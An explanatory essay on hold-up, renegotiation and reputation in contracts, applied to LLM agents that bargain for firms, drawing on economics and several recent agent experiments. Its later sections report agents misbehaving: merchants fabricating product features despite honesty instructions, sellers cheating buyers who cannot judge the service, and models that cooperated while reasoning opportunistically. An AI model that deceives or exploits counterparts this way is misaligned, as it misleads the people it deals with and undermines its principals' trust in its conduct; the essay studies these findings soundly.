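Once the mill has paid for the line, the bargaining range runs from 10 to 15 dollars a sack. The chain reopens the deal, and an equal split gives a price of 12.50. The mill's profit has risen from 1 dollar a sack to 2.50, or by 1,500 dollars in total, which doesn't cover the 2,000 it spent. In this situation, known as the hold-up problem, a mill that expects the chain to reopen the deal will not install the line, even though it would leave the two sides 1,000 dollars better off combined.

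If neither side could change the price of 14 without the other's consent, the mill could refuse to reopen it and keep the whole saving, so it would install the line. A right to abandon the price unilaterally therefore threatens this investment, but renegotiation by mutual consent does not.

Investments that benefit the other side are harder to protect. In an example from *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a supplier can spend 8,000 dollars adapting a seawater treatment unit to fit an aquarium's tank walls, which raises the unit's value to the aquarium from 10,000 to 22,000. Nobody else wants the unit, so once the supplier has spent the money, the aquarium can offer only 1,000. The supplier accepts because it loses 7,000 if it does and 8,000 if it refuses. A supplier that foresees this doesn't adapt the unit.

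The contract could rule out any sale except through an option, which gives the aquarium the right but not the duty to buy at 15,000 dollars. The aquarium would use the option only if the supplier had adapted the unit, so the supplier would adapt it and earn 7,000 dollars. But if the aquarium can ignore the option and make a lower offer, the supplier is no better protected than before.

Two parties might therefore want to promise at signing never to reopen the deal. But Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, observe that courts don't usually stop parties from replacing a contract by mutual agreement, and that this freedom can make a contract worth less to both sides when they sign it.

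### Five contracts, tested on people and on agents

People do not behave quite as this theory predicts. Hoppe and Schmitz (2011, *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*) found in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants that options increased investment even when the buyer could renegotiate. Yao and colleagues gave the same problem to LLM agents.

Their main experiment had 1,440 games. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played each other in both roles, and Sol also played itself. The agents had instructions to maximise their principal's profit and knew the two firms would never meet again. Each pairing played 96 business scenarios under each of five kinds of contract. The table shows how often both sides took part and the seller made the investment. The human figures come from the earlier experiment, which used the same numbers in euros.

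| Contract | What happens after the seller decides whether to adapt | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Buyer names a price, seller accepts or rejects | 41.5% | 0% |
| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention 15,000 as a common price that binds nobody | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | Sale at 15,000, adapted or not | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option | Buyer may buy at 15,000, otherwise no sale | 90.9% | 100% |
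| Renegotiable option | Buyer may buy at 15,000 or offer its own price | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents invested exactly when purely selfish players would, according to theory. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract, because the seller would have had no reason to adapt the unit and the buyer would have paid 15,000 for something worth 10,000. Among people, 46 of 64 pairs signed it.

No seller adapted the unit under a renegotiable option, so Yao and colleagues asked new buyer agents what they would pay for an adapted one. These buyers offered at most 1,000 dollars for a unit worth at least 22,000. Buyers that continued from their own earlier moves occasionally offered more. Opus offered at least the cost of adapting in 11 of 64 cases without a contract and 3 of 64 with a renegotiable option. But on average, adapting raised the offer by less than 1,500 dollars. When 768 seller agents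 that had supposedly adapted the unit received a low offer, all of them accepted it.

The results hardly changed without the instruction to maximise profit, so that instruction was not responsible for them. They also changed little when Yao and colleagues described the rules in plain business language, left out the statement that the deal was a one-off, asked for decisions without reasons or had the agents act through software tools. A third model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behaved in much the same way. Across all these games, 5,194 sellers had to decide whether to adapt the unit without a binding option to protect them, and two adapted it. One was a DeepSeek seller that expected the buyer to pay the full value of 22,000, but the buyer offered 1,000.

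A model might have learned that options protect investment and applied this as a rule of thumb. To test this, Yao and colleagues set some option prices so low that the buyer would buy even an unadapted unit, some below the cost of adapting, and some so high that the buyer would never buy. In all these cases, adapting the unit would have reduced the seller's profit, and 184 of the 185 sellers that reached the decision did not adapt.

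The results reversed when the seller made the final offer. Without a contract, all 192 sellers adapted the unit and then charged nearly its full value. With a renegotiable option, none of the sellers adapted it. The buyer could use the option to get an adapted unit for 15,000, which capped the seller's profit at 7,000 after costs. A seller that left the unit unadapted could charge about 10,000 and had no costs.

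A single take-it-or-leave-it offer is an extreme form of bargaining because it gives one side all the power. But this investment would not have paid off for the seller under an equal split either. The seller would have received 11,000 for an adapted unit and 5,000 for an unadapted one, and the 6,000 difference is less than the 8,000 cost of the investment. To come out ahead, the seller would have needed more than two thirds of the added value.

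The game has other, more important limits. The agents couldn't exchange messages or make counteroffers, and they had no future business to lose. Being able to talk, bargain or trade again might have changed their behaviour. The agents also knew every possible outcome from the start, so nothing unforeseen could happen. Still, the experiment shows that an agent that can safely take the whole gain will usually take it, and that its counterpart will expect this.

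### What a signed price means to people

People invest under a renegotiable option even though it offers no more legal protection than having no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest this is because the contract changes what people feel they deserve, an idea from Hart and Moore's *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). A seller who has signed a contract that mentions $15,000 may angrily reject an offer of $1,000. The buyer expects this and offers more, which makes it safer for the seller to invest.

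In Hart and Moore's model, a court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. It can determine whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether the cake was any good. People willingly keep to the spirit if they get what they feel entitled to. Otherwise they "shade", holding back effort or cooperation that no court can enforce. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows, and each dollar of disappointment leads it to impose a loss of θ dollars on the other side, where θ is between 0 and 1.

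Suppose the flour contract allowed any price from 13 to 15 dollars. At 14, the chain pays 1 dollar more than it hoped and the mill receives 1 dollar less. If θ is one half, the mill's careless deliveries cost the chain 50 cents a sack, and the chain's awkwardness about small requests costs the mill the same, so half the gain from the new deal is lost. A contract with a single price avoids these losses but cannot adapt to a change in costs.

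There is good evidence for the effect in people. In the experiments reported in *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder, 2011), people shaded much more under flexible contracts than under rigid ones. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2014) found that the effect persisted when people could make informal agreements and revise their contracts.

Yao and colleagues found almost no sign of it in LLM agents. Mentioning a reference price made no difference, and sellers accepted low offers whether or not they had a contract. The nearest exception was Opus sellers that did not have to explain their decisions, which rejected 21 of 65 offers of zero under a renegotiable option but only 2 of 96 without a contract. Rejecting an offer of zero costs the seller nothing, so this is at most a weak preference.

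If this holds more generally, agents may be able to use flexible prices that would cause resentment between people, but their principals would lose the protection that resentment provides. A human sales manager who would walk out over an insulting offer gives the other side a reason not to make one. An agent that accepts anything above zero removes that reason. A principal could instruct its agent to reject offers below some limit, but this would deter low offers only if the other side knew about the limit and believed the agent would keep to it.

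Agents may also hold back without any grievance because they gain from it, as the ContractSim customers did when they kept the final payment. People still mill the flour and drive the vans, and the mill's owner may resent a price that her agent accepted without complaint. Contracts between agents may therefore still need to account for human feelings.

### How the law separates adjustment from extortion

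In *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico* (1902), the Ninth Circuit's classic case on forced renegotiation, the workers had the stronger bargaining position. According to Wiki Law School's *Alaska Packers v. Domenico*, fishermen agreed in the spring of 1900 to work the salmon season in Alaska for 50 or 60 dollars each, plus 2 cents a fish. In May they stopped work and demanded a base payment of 100 dollars. The company's superintendent agreed, but the company later refused to pay the increase. The court sided with the company because the men had promised nothing new in return, according to LSD's student brief, *Alaska Packers' Ass'n v. Domenico*.

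This rule stops extortion, but it also blocks honest changes. Even if the chain freely agreed to pay 14 dollars after the toxin, the new price might not bind the chain, because the mill would be promising only the flour it already owed.

For sales of goods in the US, section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code now makes a change to a contract binding even if one side gives nothing new in return, but both sides must act in good faith. According to the official comment, in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a change extorted "without legitimate commercial reason" has no effect. A seller may need an "objectively demonstrable reason" for its request, though that reason need not be strong enough to excuse it from performing. Courts have applied similar reasoning to services. In 1974, Rhode Island's highest court upheld an extra 10,000 dollars a year for a refuse collector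 whose work had unexpectedly increased.

The regulator's order gives the mill's agent a demonstrable reason to ask for a higher price. If the mill's cost is still 7 dollars and its agent claims 13, the agent has no such reason, and the chain should be able to get out of the new price if it discovers the false claim.

Threats are harder to judge. The *Sales and Leases Outline* lists threatening to breach as a common example of bad faith, but says that insisting on one's contractual rights is not. An agent that writes "we will stop delivering at 10 dollars" may be doing either, depending on whether the law excuses the mill. The agent may not know whether it does, so it would be safer to state the reason, attach the evidence and keep delivering while the question is open.

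The parties can also agree that only a signed document may change their contract. New York's version of the section extended this to other signed records from June 2026 (New York State Senate, *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*, 2025). Such a clause helps stop two agents from changing the price by accident in a long conversation, but a court may still treat later conduct, such as paying a higher price for months, as giving up the right to object.

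### Claims that the other side cannot judge

Sometimes the seller also knows more than the buyer's agent about what the goods are worth to the buyer. Suppose the mill's agent reports that a newly discovered fungus will make the agreed type of flour spoil within days, and recommends a more expensive type. The chain's agent has never heard of the fungus, and it doesn't know whether the report is true, what the other flour costs to make, or how much the change would help the cafes.

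*Unforeseen Contingency and Renegotiation with Asymmetric Information* models this situation. Only the seller knows the relevant facts, including how much each action is worth to the buyer. The buyer cannot entirely dismiss a claim that something unforeseen has happened, because it might be true. If the buyer does not anticipate such claims when it signs, the two sides may write a contract that appears complete and then renegotiate it to a worse outcome. The chain could end up paying for expensive flour it doesn't need.

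The weakness lies partly in the first contract. A buyer that "expects the unexpected" could include a rule for handling such claims, even though it cannot predict what they will be. For example, the contract might require the mill to show that an independent laboratory had confirmed the problem. An LLM agent could also search for reports of the fungus within seconds, which a busy cafe owner might not do, but this would help only with public facts. Nobody has yet tested LLM agents on this model.

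Some waste may be unavoidable when both sides have private information. *Incomplete Information, Renegotiation, and Breach of Contract* (Lee, 2005) considers two parties that each have private information about their outside options. In this case, a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no method of renegotiation can always lead to the efficient outcome, however skilled the negotiators are. The parties would have to make some of the information public or accept that they will sometimes miss a good deal.

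### Checking claims and limiting what reopens

The most direct protection against a false claim is to check it. The mill could provide an invoice for the heat treatment or let an auditor see its accounts. The chain does not have to check every claim if a false one carries a penalty. Suppose it audits a fraction *a* of claims, and a mill caught lying goes back to the old price and pays a penalty *F*. Lying is unprofitable on average if *aF* is greater than (1 − *a*) × 4,000. With a penalty of 4,000 dollars, the chain has to audit more than half of all claims, and with 12,000, more than a quarter. US courts generally won't enforce a penalty far above the likely loss, so the chain may need frequent audits.

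Proof of the mill's cost does not guarantee a fair price. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models bargain against copies of themselves. In one condition, the agents knew only that some price would benefit both sides. In another, they knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value. The researchers scored each result with a measure based on the Nash product, with 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal.

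In Erdogan and colleagues' games of up to six messages, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.83 with exact information, up from 0.71 without it. Two other models did worse when they knew the exact figures. GPT-5.1 scored 0.57 instead of 0.77, and Grok 4.7 only 0.17 instead of 0.71. By contrast, the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* split the gains almost equally when both knew everything. The rules may explain some of the difference. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, both agents named a price at the same time and traded at the midpoint. In Erdogan and colleagues' games, the last message could only accept or reject, so an agent that knew its counterpart's exact limit could use the last offer to push it to that limit.

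The mill could therefore show its accounts to a neutral auditor or program that reports only whether its costs have risen enough to justify a new price. The chain's agent would get the evidence it needs without learning the mill's limit.

The agents can also limit what they reopen. Hart and Moore describe the fear that any change will be "the thin end of the wedge", because once one price change is possible, each side may demand everything. They argue that any flexibility in price should be part of the original contract. A clause could state that if a new legal requirement raises the cost of a sack, the price rises by two thirds of the documented increase and nothing else changes. After the toxin, the price would be 10 + 4 = 14 dollars without further bargaining.

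Yao and colleagues' results support closing some terms completely, since only the option that ruled out renegotiation led agents to invest. But an unforeseen event can make a closed price wrong. Suppose the unit's value to the aquarium rose by 6,000 dollars, to 16,000 unadapted and 28,000 adapted. The aquarium would then buy at the closed price of 15,000 whether or not the unit was adapted, so the supplier would have no reason to adapt it. The sellers in the experiment recognised this problem when they faced similar prices, but could not fix it.

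Paying for the investment separately may work better. If the chain and the mill each pay 1,000 dollars towards the treatment line and later split the savings equally, each receives 1,500 dollars and ends up 500 dollars ahead. They can leave the flour price open. This arrangement requires proof that the mill has installed the line, which an invoice and a visit could provide. It would not have worked in the aquarium game, where no court could verify the adaptation.

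### Deliveries during the talks, and the last offer

A party can gain by renegotiating at a bad moment for the other side. Suppose the mill stops delivering and the chain needs several days to arrange another supplier. During those days, the chain's outside option is to go without flour, so it would pay up to 16 dollars a sack. The bargaining range now runs from 13 to 16 dollars, and an equal split gives 14.50. If the new price lasts for the remaining 1,000 sacks, the mill earns an extra 500 dollars because the chain depended on it for a few days.

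A duty to keep delivering during talks removes this advantage, but if the old price also continues, the chain gains from delay. The agents can deal with both problems by backdating the new price to the day of the request. Until they agree, the chain pays 10 dollars a sack and places another 5 in escrow, an account that neither side controls. The escrow can then cover whatever price they settle on, and neither side gains by stalling. A mill short of cash may need some of the escrowed money early, and the chain may not get that money back if the claim is false and the mill goes bankrupt. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule on LLM agents.

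The parties should also decide in advance who makes the final offer. In the flour deal, that side could take nearly all of the 2-dollar gain, with the chain offering just above 13 or the mill asking just below 15. A good argument for letting the mill make the offer is that the chain doesn't know the mill's cost, so it might offer too little and lose the deal. The mill can look up the market price and ask for slightly less, so the deal goes ahead whenever the mill is the cheaper supplier. The chain can ignore any claims about cost and compare the offer with 15 dollars.

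The mill would also keep all the savings from a treatment line, so it would install one. Among people, this kind of protection works less well than in theory. *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2004) reports that investment still fell short of the efficient level when the other side's outside option determined the price.

The chain, however, gains almost nothing from the new deal. A cap of 14 dollars would give the chain half the gain, and the mill would still keep any savings because the cap does not depend on its costs. The deal would then fail only if the mill's cost is between 14 and 15 dollars. But a cap can also do harm, as it did when the aquarium's supplier made the offer. By the same arithmetic, the option price there would have had to be above 18,000 dollars, because the supplier could earn 10,000 without spending the 8,000 needed to adapt the unit.

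Alternatively, both agents could submit a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. With up to six rounds, the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* reached a deal in at least 97.5% of games under every condition. A single round is riskier. In Erdogan and colleagues' one-round auctions with three buyers and three sellers, giving everyone exact values instead of only their ranking cut the gains from 94.6% to 64.1% of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5. Agents given exact values demanded better prices and missed profitable trades. That market differs from a deal between two firms, but the results suggest that agents using sealed offers should have several rounds and should not see each other's exact limits.

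## Can trust and custom hold a deal together between AI agents?

Audits, escrow accounts and rules about the last offer cost money to set up, and most of them need a court or another outsider to back them. Firms run by people often need fewer of these safeguards because, when a deal goes wrong, they can rely on trust, the habits of their trade and the wish to do business again.

### How firms settle trouble among themselves

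Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin. Under contract law, a buyer who cancelled an order owed the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept this. A buyer might also pay more than the contract price after an unusual change in circumstances, which is what the mill wants after the grain toxin.

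Even firms whose contracts covered the problem often negotiated as if they had no contract. One purchasing agent explained that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other". The contract still had some influence, because a firm demanding a right was in a better position than one asking for a favour. Macaulay's sample was small and not random, and it included no food producers.

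Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, quotes the economist Oliver Williamson's conclusion that firms settle contract disputes more often by private ordering (rules that the parties or their trade make and enforce themselves) than in court.

Macaulay found several reasons why firms behaved well without the threat of a lawsuit. A salesperson and a purchasing agent might have known each other for 25 years, and they exchanged gossip, dinners and Christmas gifts. Salespeople who had to face angry customers put pressure on their own production staff. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' managers, and purchasing agents discussed bad suppliers at trade meetings. AI agents could exchange report cards after every delivery, but they have no old friendships to give them a reason to behave well.

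In *The New Social Contract* (1980), the legal scholar Ian Macneil described the expectations that develop in long relationships. These relational norms include flexibility when circumstances change, give and take, and a willingness to preserve the relationship. They don't depend on a written term, so they can apply to an event that nobody foresaw.

Diamond dealers built a private legal system on trust and custom. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose 2,000 members agreed to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of the courts. If a member did not comply with a judgment within ten working days, the club posted his picture on its premises and told every diamond exchange in the world federation. If he paid promptly, the case officially stayed secret. Of about 150 disputes a year, an estimated 85% ended in conciliation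 before arbitration began.

The arbitrators settled common disputes consistently, following well-known trade customs. They either refused to hear complex disputes or decided them unpredictably, and many dealers thought the arbitrators tended to split the difference. A dispute over a new toxin would probably count as complex. When something unforeseen happens, custom may be more useful for guiding conduct, such as telling the other side at once and continuing to deliver, than for setting the new price.

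Even a long-established system can fail. Richman (2017) reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among diamond dealers has eroded in recent years and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### When a promise enforces itself

Economists study such arrangements as relational contracts, which *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2002) defines as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. In a simple example from *Norms and the Theory of the Firm*, a buyer promises to pay a certain price as long as the goods are of high quality. The seller promises to supply high quality unless the buyer breaks her promise, and low quality from then on if she does. The buyer could gain once by falsely claiming that the goods were bad, but she would lose all future trade in high-quality goods.

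Suppose the cafe chain has informally promised to pay the mill 14 dollars a sack in any year when the mill's costs jump through no fault of its own. The promise is too vague for a court to enforce, so the chain can still insist on the contract price of 10. The toxin then raises the mill's costs for one year. The chain would save 4 dollars a sack that year by breaking its promise. But the mill would never trade with it again, and the chain would lose 5 dollars a sack in every later year, because it would pay 15 dollars elsewhere for flour the mill would have sold it for 10.

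The chain gives less weight to later losses. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, where δ is the discount factor, the future losses add up to 5δ + 5δ² + 5δ³ and so on, which equals 5δ/(1 − δ). The chain keeps its promise if

4 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 4/9.

If the chain can borrow at 10% interest and expects to trade with the mill indefinitely, its δ is about 0.91. That future trade is worth 50 dollars a sack to the chain, so it will pay the extra 4. But δ also depends on how likely the relationship is to last. If there is only a 40% chance each year that the two will still be trading a year later, δ is at most 0.4 and the chain will break its promise.

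A known end date is worse still. In the last year, neither side has any future trade to lose, so informal promises fail. Both sides can predict this, so in the year before they have no future cooperation to protect either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, back to the first.

Both sides usually have something to gain by cheating. Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) shows that a deal can still hold if their combined gain from cheating does not exceed the combined value of future trade, because the two sides can make up for an imbalance with payments to each other.

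An unforeseen event can increase the temptation to break the deal or reduce the value of the relationship. Suppose a new supplier permanently offers flour at 10.50 dollars a sack. The chain would lose only 50 cents a sack each year by falling out with the mill, so the minimum δ would rise from 4/9 to 8/9.

Written terms can make informal promises easier to keep. Looking back on twenty years of their research, Gibbons, Baker and Murphy mention work on how formal contracts might help firms with "relational adaptation" as events unfold. If the flour contract already required the chain to pay 2 of the extra 4 dollars, the chain would save only 2 dollars by breaking its informal promise to pay the rest. It would then keep the promise whenever δ is at least 2/7.

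### Do AI agents meet the conditions?

The threat of lost trade can hold a party to its promise only if the other side can recognise that party later and remembers the breach, and if whoever decides whether to keep the promise takes the loss into account. These conditions usually all hold for human traders, but with AI agents some can hold without the others.

A principal can create a new agent with a new name in seconds. If the chain could cheat the mill and return under another name at the old price, it would lose nothing. If mills charged every unknown buyer 15 dollars a sack for the first year, cheating would cost the chain 5δ, and it would keep its promise if δ were at least 4/5. The diamond club also required applicants to have two years in the industry, and new members paid 5,000 dollars and spent two years on probation. But barriers like these burden honest newcomers too.

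An LLM does not retain earlier conversations unless the software around it stores a record. With a good record, an agent could look up every late delivery from the past ten years, which few purchasing managers could recall, but it would still need to use the record sensibly.

Unlike its principal, the model also has no income to lose from future trade. An agent told to maximise profit on the present contract may therefore act as if δ were zero. This seems easy to correct, since the agents in ContractSim broke far fewer contracts when told that a breach might lose them future ones.

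A principal can also replace her agent's model overnight. Her interest in future trade stays the same, but the old agent's record becomes a weaker guide to how the new one will behave. Even an unchanged agent's record can mislead. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 24 games, judging their reasoning and messages as well as their actions, and found cases where a model cooperated while reasoning opportunistically. Such an agent might behave well for years and then exploit its partner when a surprise made that profitable, though this is an inference.

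Finally, copies of one model may act for thousands of firms. The mill can learn something about a new buyer's agent from its experience with other copies, which is impossible with human staff. But a counterpart that finds a way to exploit one copy can use the same method against all the others.

### Trust scores that agents did not use well

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents could learn whom to trust and benefit from that knowledge. In its framework, TASMAN, five agents negotiate over a project with five issues, each with four options. A proposal passes if at least four agents accept it. One agent's secret goal is for every negotiation to fail.

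The same five agents play 20 games of up to 15 rounds. After each game, they give each other private trust scores between 0 and 1, and they carry only these scores into the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the first, the agent counted good and bad actions, and a formula calculated the score from the counts. In the second, the agent scored five specified kinds of behaviour. In the third, it chose its own criteria.

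In the main setting, where two of the four honest agents were hard bargainers, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. But having the scores did not significantly increase the share of games that ended in a deal.

Agents built on Grok 4.1 Fast did better when the researchers also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In a second setting, with one hard bargainer, they reached a deal in up to 68.5% of games, compared with 45.5% without scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash formed the most accurate scores but gained less from them. It reached a deal in at most 52.5% of games in that setting, compared with 36.5% without scores, and made no significant gain in the main setting. The explanation did not help significantly when the scores were random or all the same, so the agents needed both good information and advice on using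 it.

Every game had a possible deal that suited all four honest agents, who could have passed it without the saboteur. Most failures were near misses in which one hard bargainer rejected an acceptable proposal from an honest agent, hoping for a better one, and the saboteur rejected it too. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized in only 0.8% of these cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

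Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because the others either reached a deal in nearly every game or often accepted deals below their own minimum. TASMAN ends each game when the agents reach a deal, so no agent has to keep a promise or handle a surprise.

Still, the results suggest that the chain's agent needs instructions about what a trust score allows it to do. The chain does better to refuse a new price when the chance that the mill's claim of higher costs is false is above one in five. A long clean record might bring that chance well below one in five, and the owner could then let her agent accept the claim for two weeks while the mill finds the invoices.

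### Services that buyers cannot judge

The chain may not be able to tell whether the mill has heat-treated the flour properly. Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets with this problem in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, using GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers.

Four sellers compete for four buyers over 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and only the sellers know which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. An expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. The seller can charge for the expensive treatment even if it provides the cheap one. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

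Sellers were anonymous in some markets, while in others buyers could recognise each seller from round to round. The objective in the agents' instructions also varied. The table shows how often sellers gave the cheap treatment for a big problem and how much buyers earned per round. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with nearly the same rules.

| Sellers' objective | Cheated, anonymous | Cheated, identifiable | Buyer's payoff, anonymous | Buyer's payoff, identifiable |
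|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 99.8% | 86.7% | 1.61 | 2.87 |
| Own payoff | 100% | 100% | 2.50 | 0.87 |
| Fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 5.55 | 4.42 |
| Total payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 6.23 | 6.42 |
| (Human sellers) | 73% | 64% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

A sentence about the sellers' objective made far more difference than buyers' ability to recognise the sellers. When sellers pursued their own payoff, buyers who could identify them earned less than they would have by staying out.

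The buyers looked mainly at prices and kept returning to cheap sellers who had cheated them. The sellers therefore lost little future trade by cheating, so the condition for a self-enforcing promise was not met.

The design may have made reputation look weaker than it would be in practice. Everyone knew the market would end after 16 rounds, and in theory a known end removes the incentive to build a reputation. Buyers also knew only their own experiences, whereas diamond dealers heard about everyone else's. Still, the human sellers faced the same 16-round limit and cheated somewhat less when buyers could identify them.

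### Ratings based on complaints

Kuwabara found in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* that reputation systems can strengthen people's trust in strangers. Enforcing a contract, by contrast, can leave people less trusting once the enforcement stops. A platform for AI agents could pool complaints from all buyers into a rating, but some complaints will be mistaken, and the platform often cannot check them.

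*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a rating system and tests it in simulated markets based on real product catalogues, where LLM merchants wrote their own listings. Under competitive pressure, four models had fabrication rates of 63% to 80%, despite instructions to be honest.

A seller's reputation *r* lies between 0 and 1, and *D* is the rate of complaints against it. In each round, the seller's reputation falls by

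*c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ),

and then partly recovers. The constant *c* sets the general severity. The threshold τ forgives the complaints that even an honest seller would get, and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. Buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully, so a lie from that seller produces fewer complaints. With the researchers' values, a complaint rate of up to 7.5% costs nothing, and the penalty for a given excess is 4.6 times as high at a reputation of 1 as at 0.

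Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 89% without the threshold and 91% to 96% under four other penalty systems.

The penalty reduced dishonest merchants' sales but barely changed what they wrote. Fabrication fell substantially only when the software also sent agents a short note after their reputation dropped, telling them to reconsider their recent behaviour. When agents kept this lesson in memory, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for two closed ones. Without the memory, agents began to invent features again once their reputations recovered. When the researchers explained in every round how lying would affect reputation and sales, fabrication stayed near 50%.

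All four models are old, and newer ones may connect lost sales with their own conduct without being prompted. If they do not, a principal cannot count on a bad rating alone to correct her agent.

Unforeseen events create another difficulty, which the experiment did not include. Suppose the toxin delays deliveries from every mill, and complaints against honest mills rise from 5% to 20%. With a fixed threshold of 7.5%, the platform would punish them all. Yang and colleagues suggest estimating the normal complaint rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, and they set the threshold at one and a half times that rate. If the platform repeated the estimate after the toxin, the threshold would rise to 30% and the honest mills would escape punishment, but so might a mill that used the disruption to cheat a little.

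### Whose reputation should it be?

A platform could attach a rating to the agent, to the developer of its model or to its principal. The agent is the weakest choice, because its principal can rename it or replace its model.

Rating the developer would give it a reason to train honest models, and would help the mill judge a buyer with no history. But in Erlei and Meub's markets, GPT-5.1 cheated almost always or almost never, depending on its instructions. A single rating for the model would have averaged these two behaviors without describing either accurately.

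It makes most sense to attach the main rating to the principal, because she writes the agent's instructions, keeps the gains and loses the future trade. An established firm also cannot easily change its identity to escape a bad rating. The principal might suffer for a fault in the model that she could not have predicted, but she can choose and test her agent, and her counterpart cannot.

The diamond club could also hold a second party responsible for a trader's deals. A company could appoint a trader as a member, which bound the company and made the trader personally liable. An out-of-town dealer needed a member to guarantee his debts in return for a 1% commission on his trades. Similarly, a platform or developer could guarantee a new principal's first deals for a fee. Each entry in the principal's record could also name the model she used, so that counterparts could give less weight to entries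 from before she switched models.

Principals should be able to recover from a bad rating. According to Bernstein, the club suspended members more often than it expelled them, because an expelled member might feel he had nothing left to lose. A principal whose rating can never recover is in the same position and may cheat on all her remaining contracts.

### Writing fairness into the contract

Responding badly to a surprise can damage a party's reputation only if people agree on what a good response would have been. In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart (2024) propose that the parties write guiding principles such as loyalty and equity into their contract.

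In Frydlinger and Hart's model, a contract works well in normal times, but the parties must modify the service if an abnormal state occurs. Hart and Frydlinger (2023) give Covid-19 as an example in a blog post on the same work. Each side expects the other to be reasonable but has a self-serving view of what is reasonable, so both may feel wronged and "shade", as in Hart and Moore's model. Most people are inclined to follow norms such as fair-mindedness, and Frydlinger and Hart argue that including these norms in a formal contract strengthens that tendency. Their case studies and interviews make the argument plausible but cannot separate the effect of the clause from the goodwill of firms that choose to sign one.

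Suppose the flour contract includes both principles. If loyalty means giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own, the mill should keep supplying the chain, because it is still the cheaper supplier. Equity rules out leaving the mill with the whole loss. But, like "restoring equilibrium" under the hardship rules, it is consistent with both a price of 13 dollars, which shares the extra cost equally, and a price of 14 dollars, which keeps the old split of the gains. The two principles therefore reduce the disagreement about price from as much as 5 dollars to about 1.

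An LLM agent could probably produce this analysis within seconds, but it is less clear whether the agent would act on it. Among people, the principles work partly by preventing resentment. Yao and colleagues found almost no sign of resentment in LLM agents, so the agents would have to be given the principles as instructions.

The service markets give some reason for hope, since sellers told to care only about fairness rarely cheated buyers with big problems. But when these sellers were identifiable, they also provided many expensive treatments for small problems. Buyers gain more than sellers from a cheap treatment, so the expensive one made the two sides' payoffs more equal while wasting 4 each time. An agent might apply an equity clause just as literally.

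A contract clause may also influence an agent less than its principal's instructions do. If the chain's owner tells her agent to get the lowest possible price, the agent may praise equity and still insist on 10 dollars. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, explaining the rule had more effect on how much agents wrote about correcting themselves than on their listings. Unless developers train agents to care about the other side, each principal should probably repeat the contract's principles in her own instructions and state that they override the search for a better price.

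The agents could also test the principles before signing. Each would apply them separately to twenty invented surprises, such as a new tax or a collapsed bridge, and they would then compare answers. If the mill's agent answered 14 dollars and the chain's agent 13, they could define equity as keeping the original split of the gains. That definition would cover many events not on the list, but it would not help when no gains are left to divide. Human negotiators would find this tedious, and nobody seems to have tried it with LLM agents. Its main advantage is that neither side yet knows which of them the next surprise will hurt, although a mill that expects its costs to rise would still prefer answers that favour sellers.

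## How much should an agent care about the other side?

A contract can name loyalty and equity as its principles, but each agent still works for only one of the two firms. Suppose that, after the toxin, the chain's agent overlooks the other supplier, which charges 15 dollars a sack, and offers the mill 15.90. The mill's agent could accept, suggest 14 dollars instead, or point out the mistake. The right choice depends on what an agent owes a firm it does not represent.

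### Three views of loyalty

Wyse and colleagues, who built the CT-Bench game, argue for the strictest view, that an agent should serve its principal and cooperate with other agents only when both sides gain. A person who gives an agent access to her bank account does not want it to donate her money to a good cause, or to accept a poor deal because the other side asked politely. The money is hers, so any generosity should be her choice. Such agents can still cooperate, because a contract lets them commit to deals that benefit both sides.

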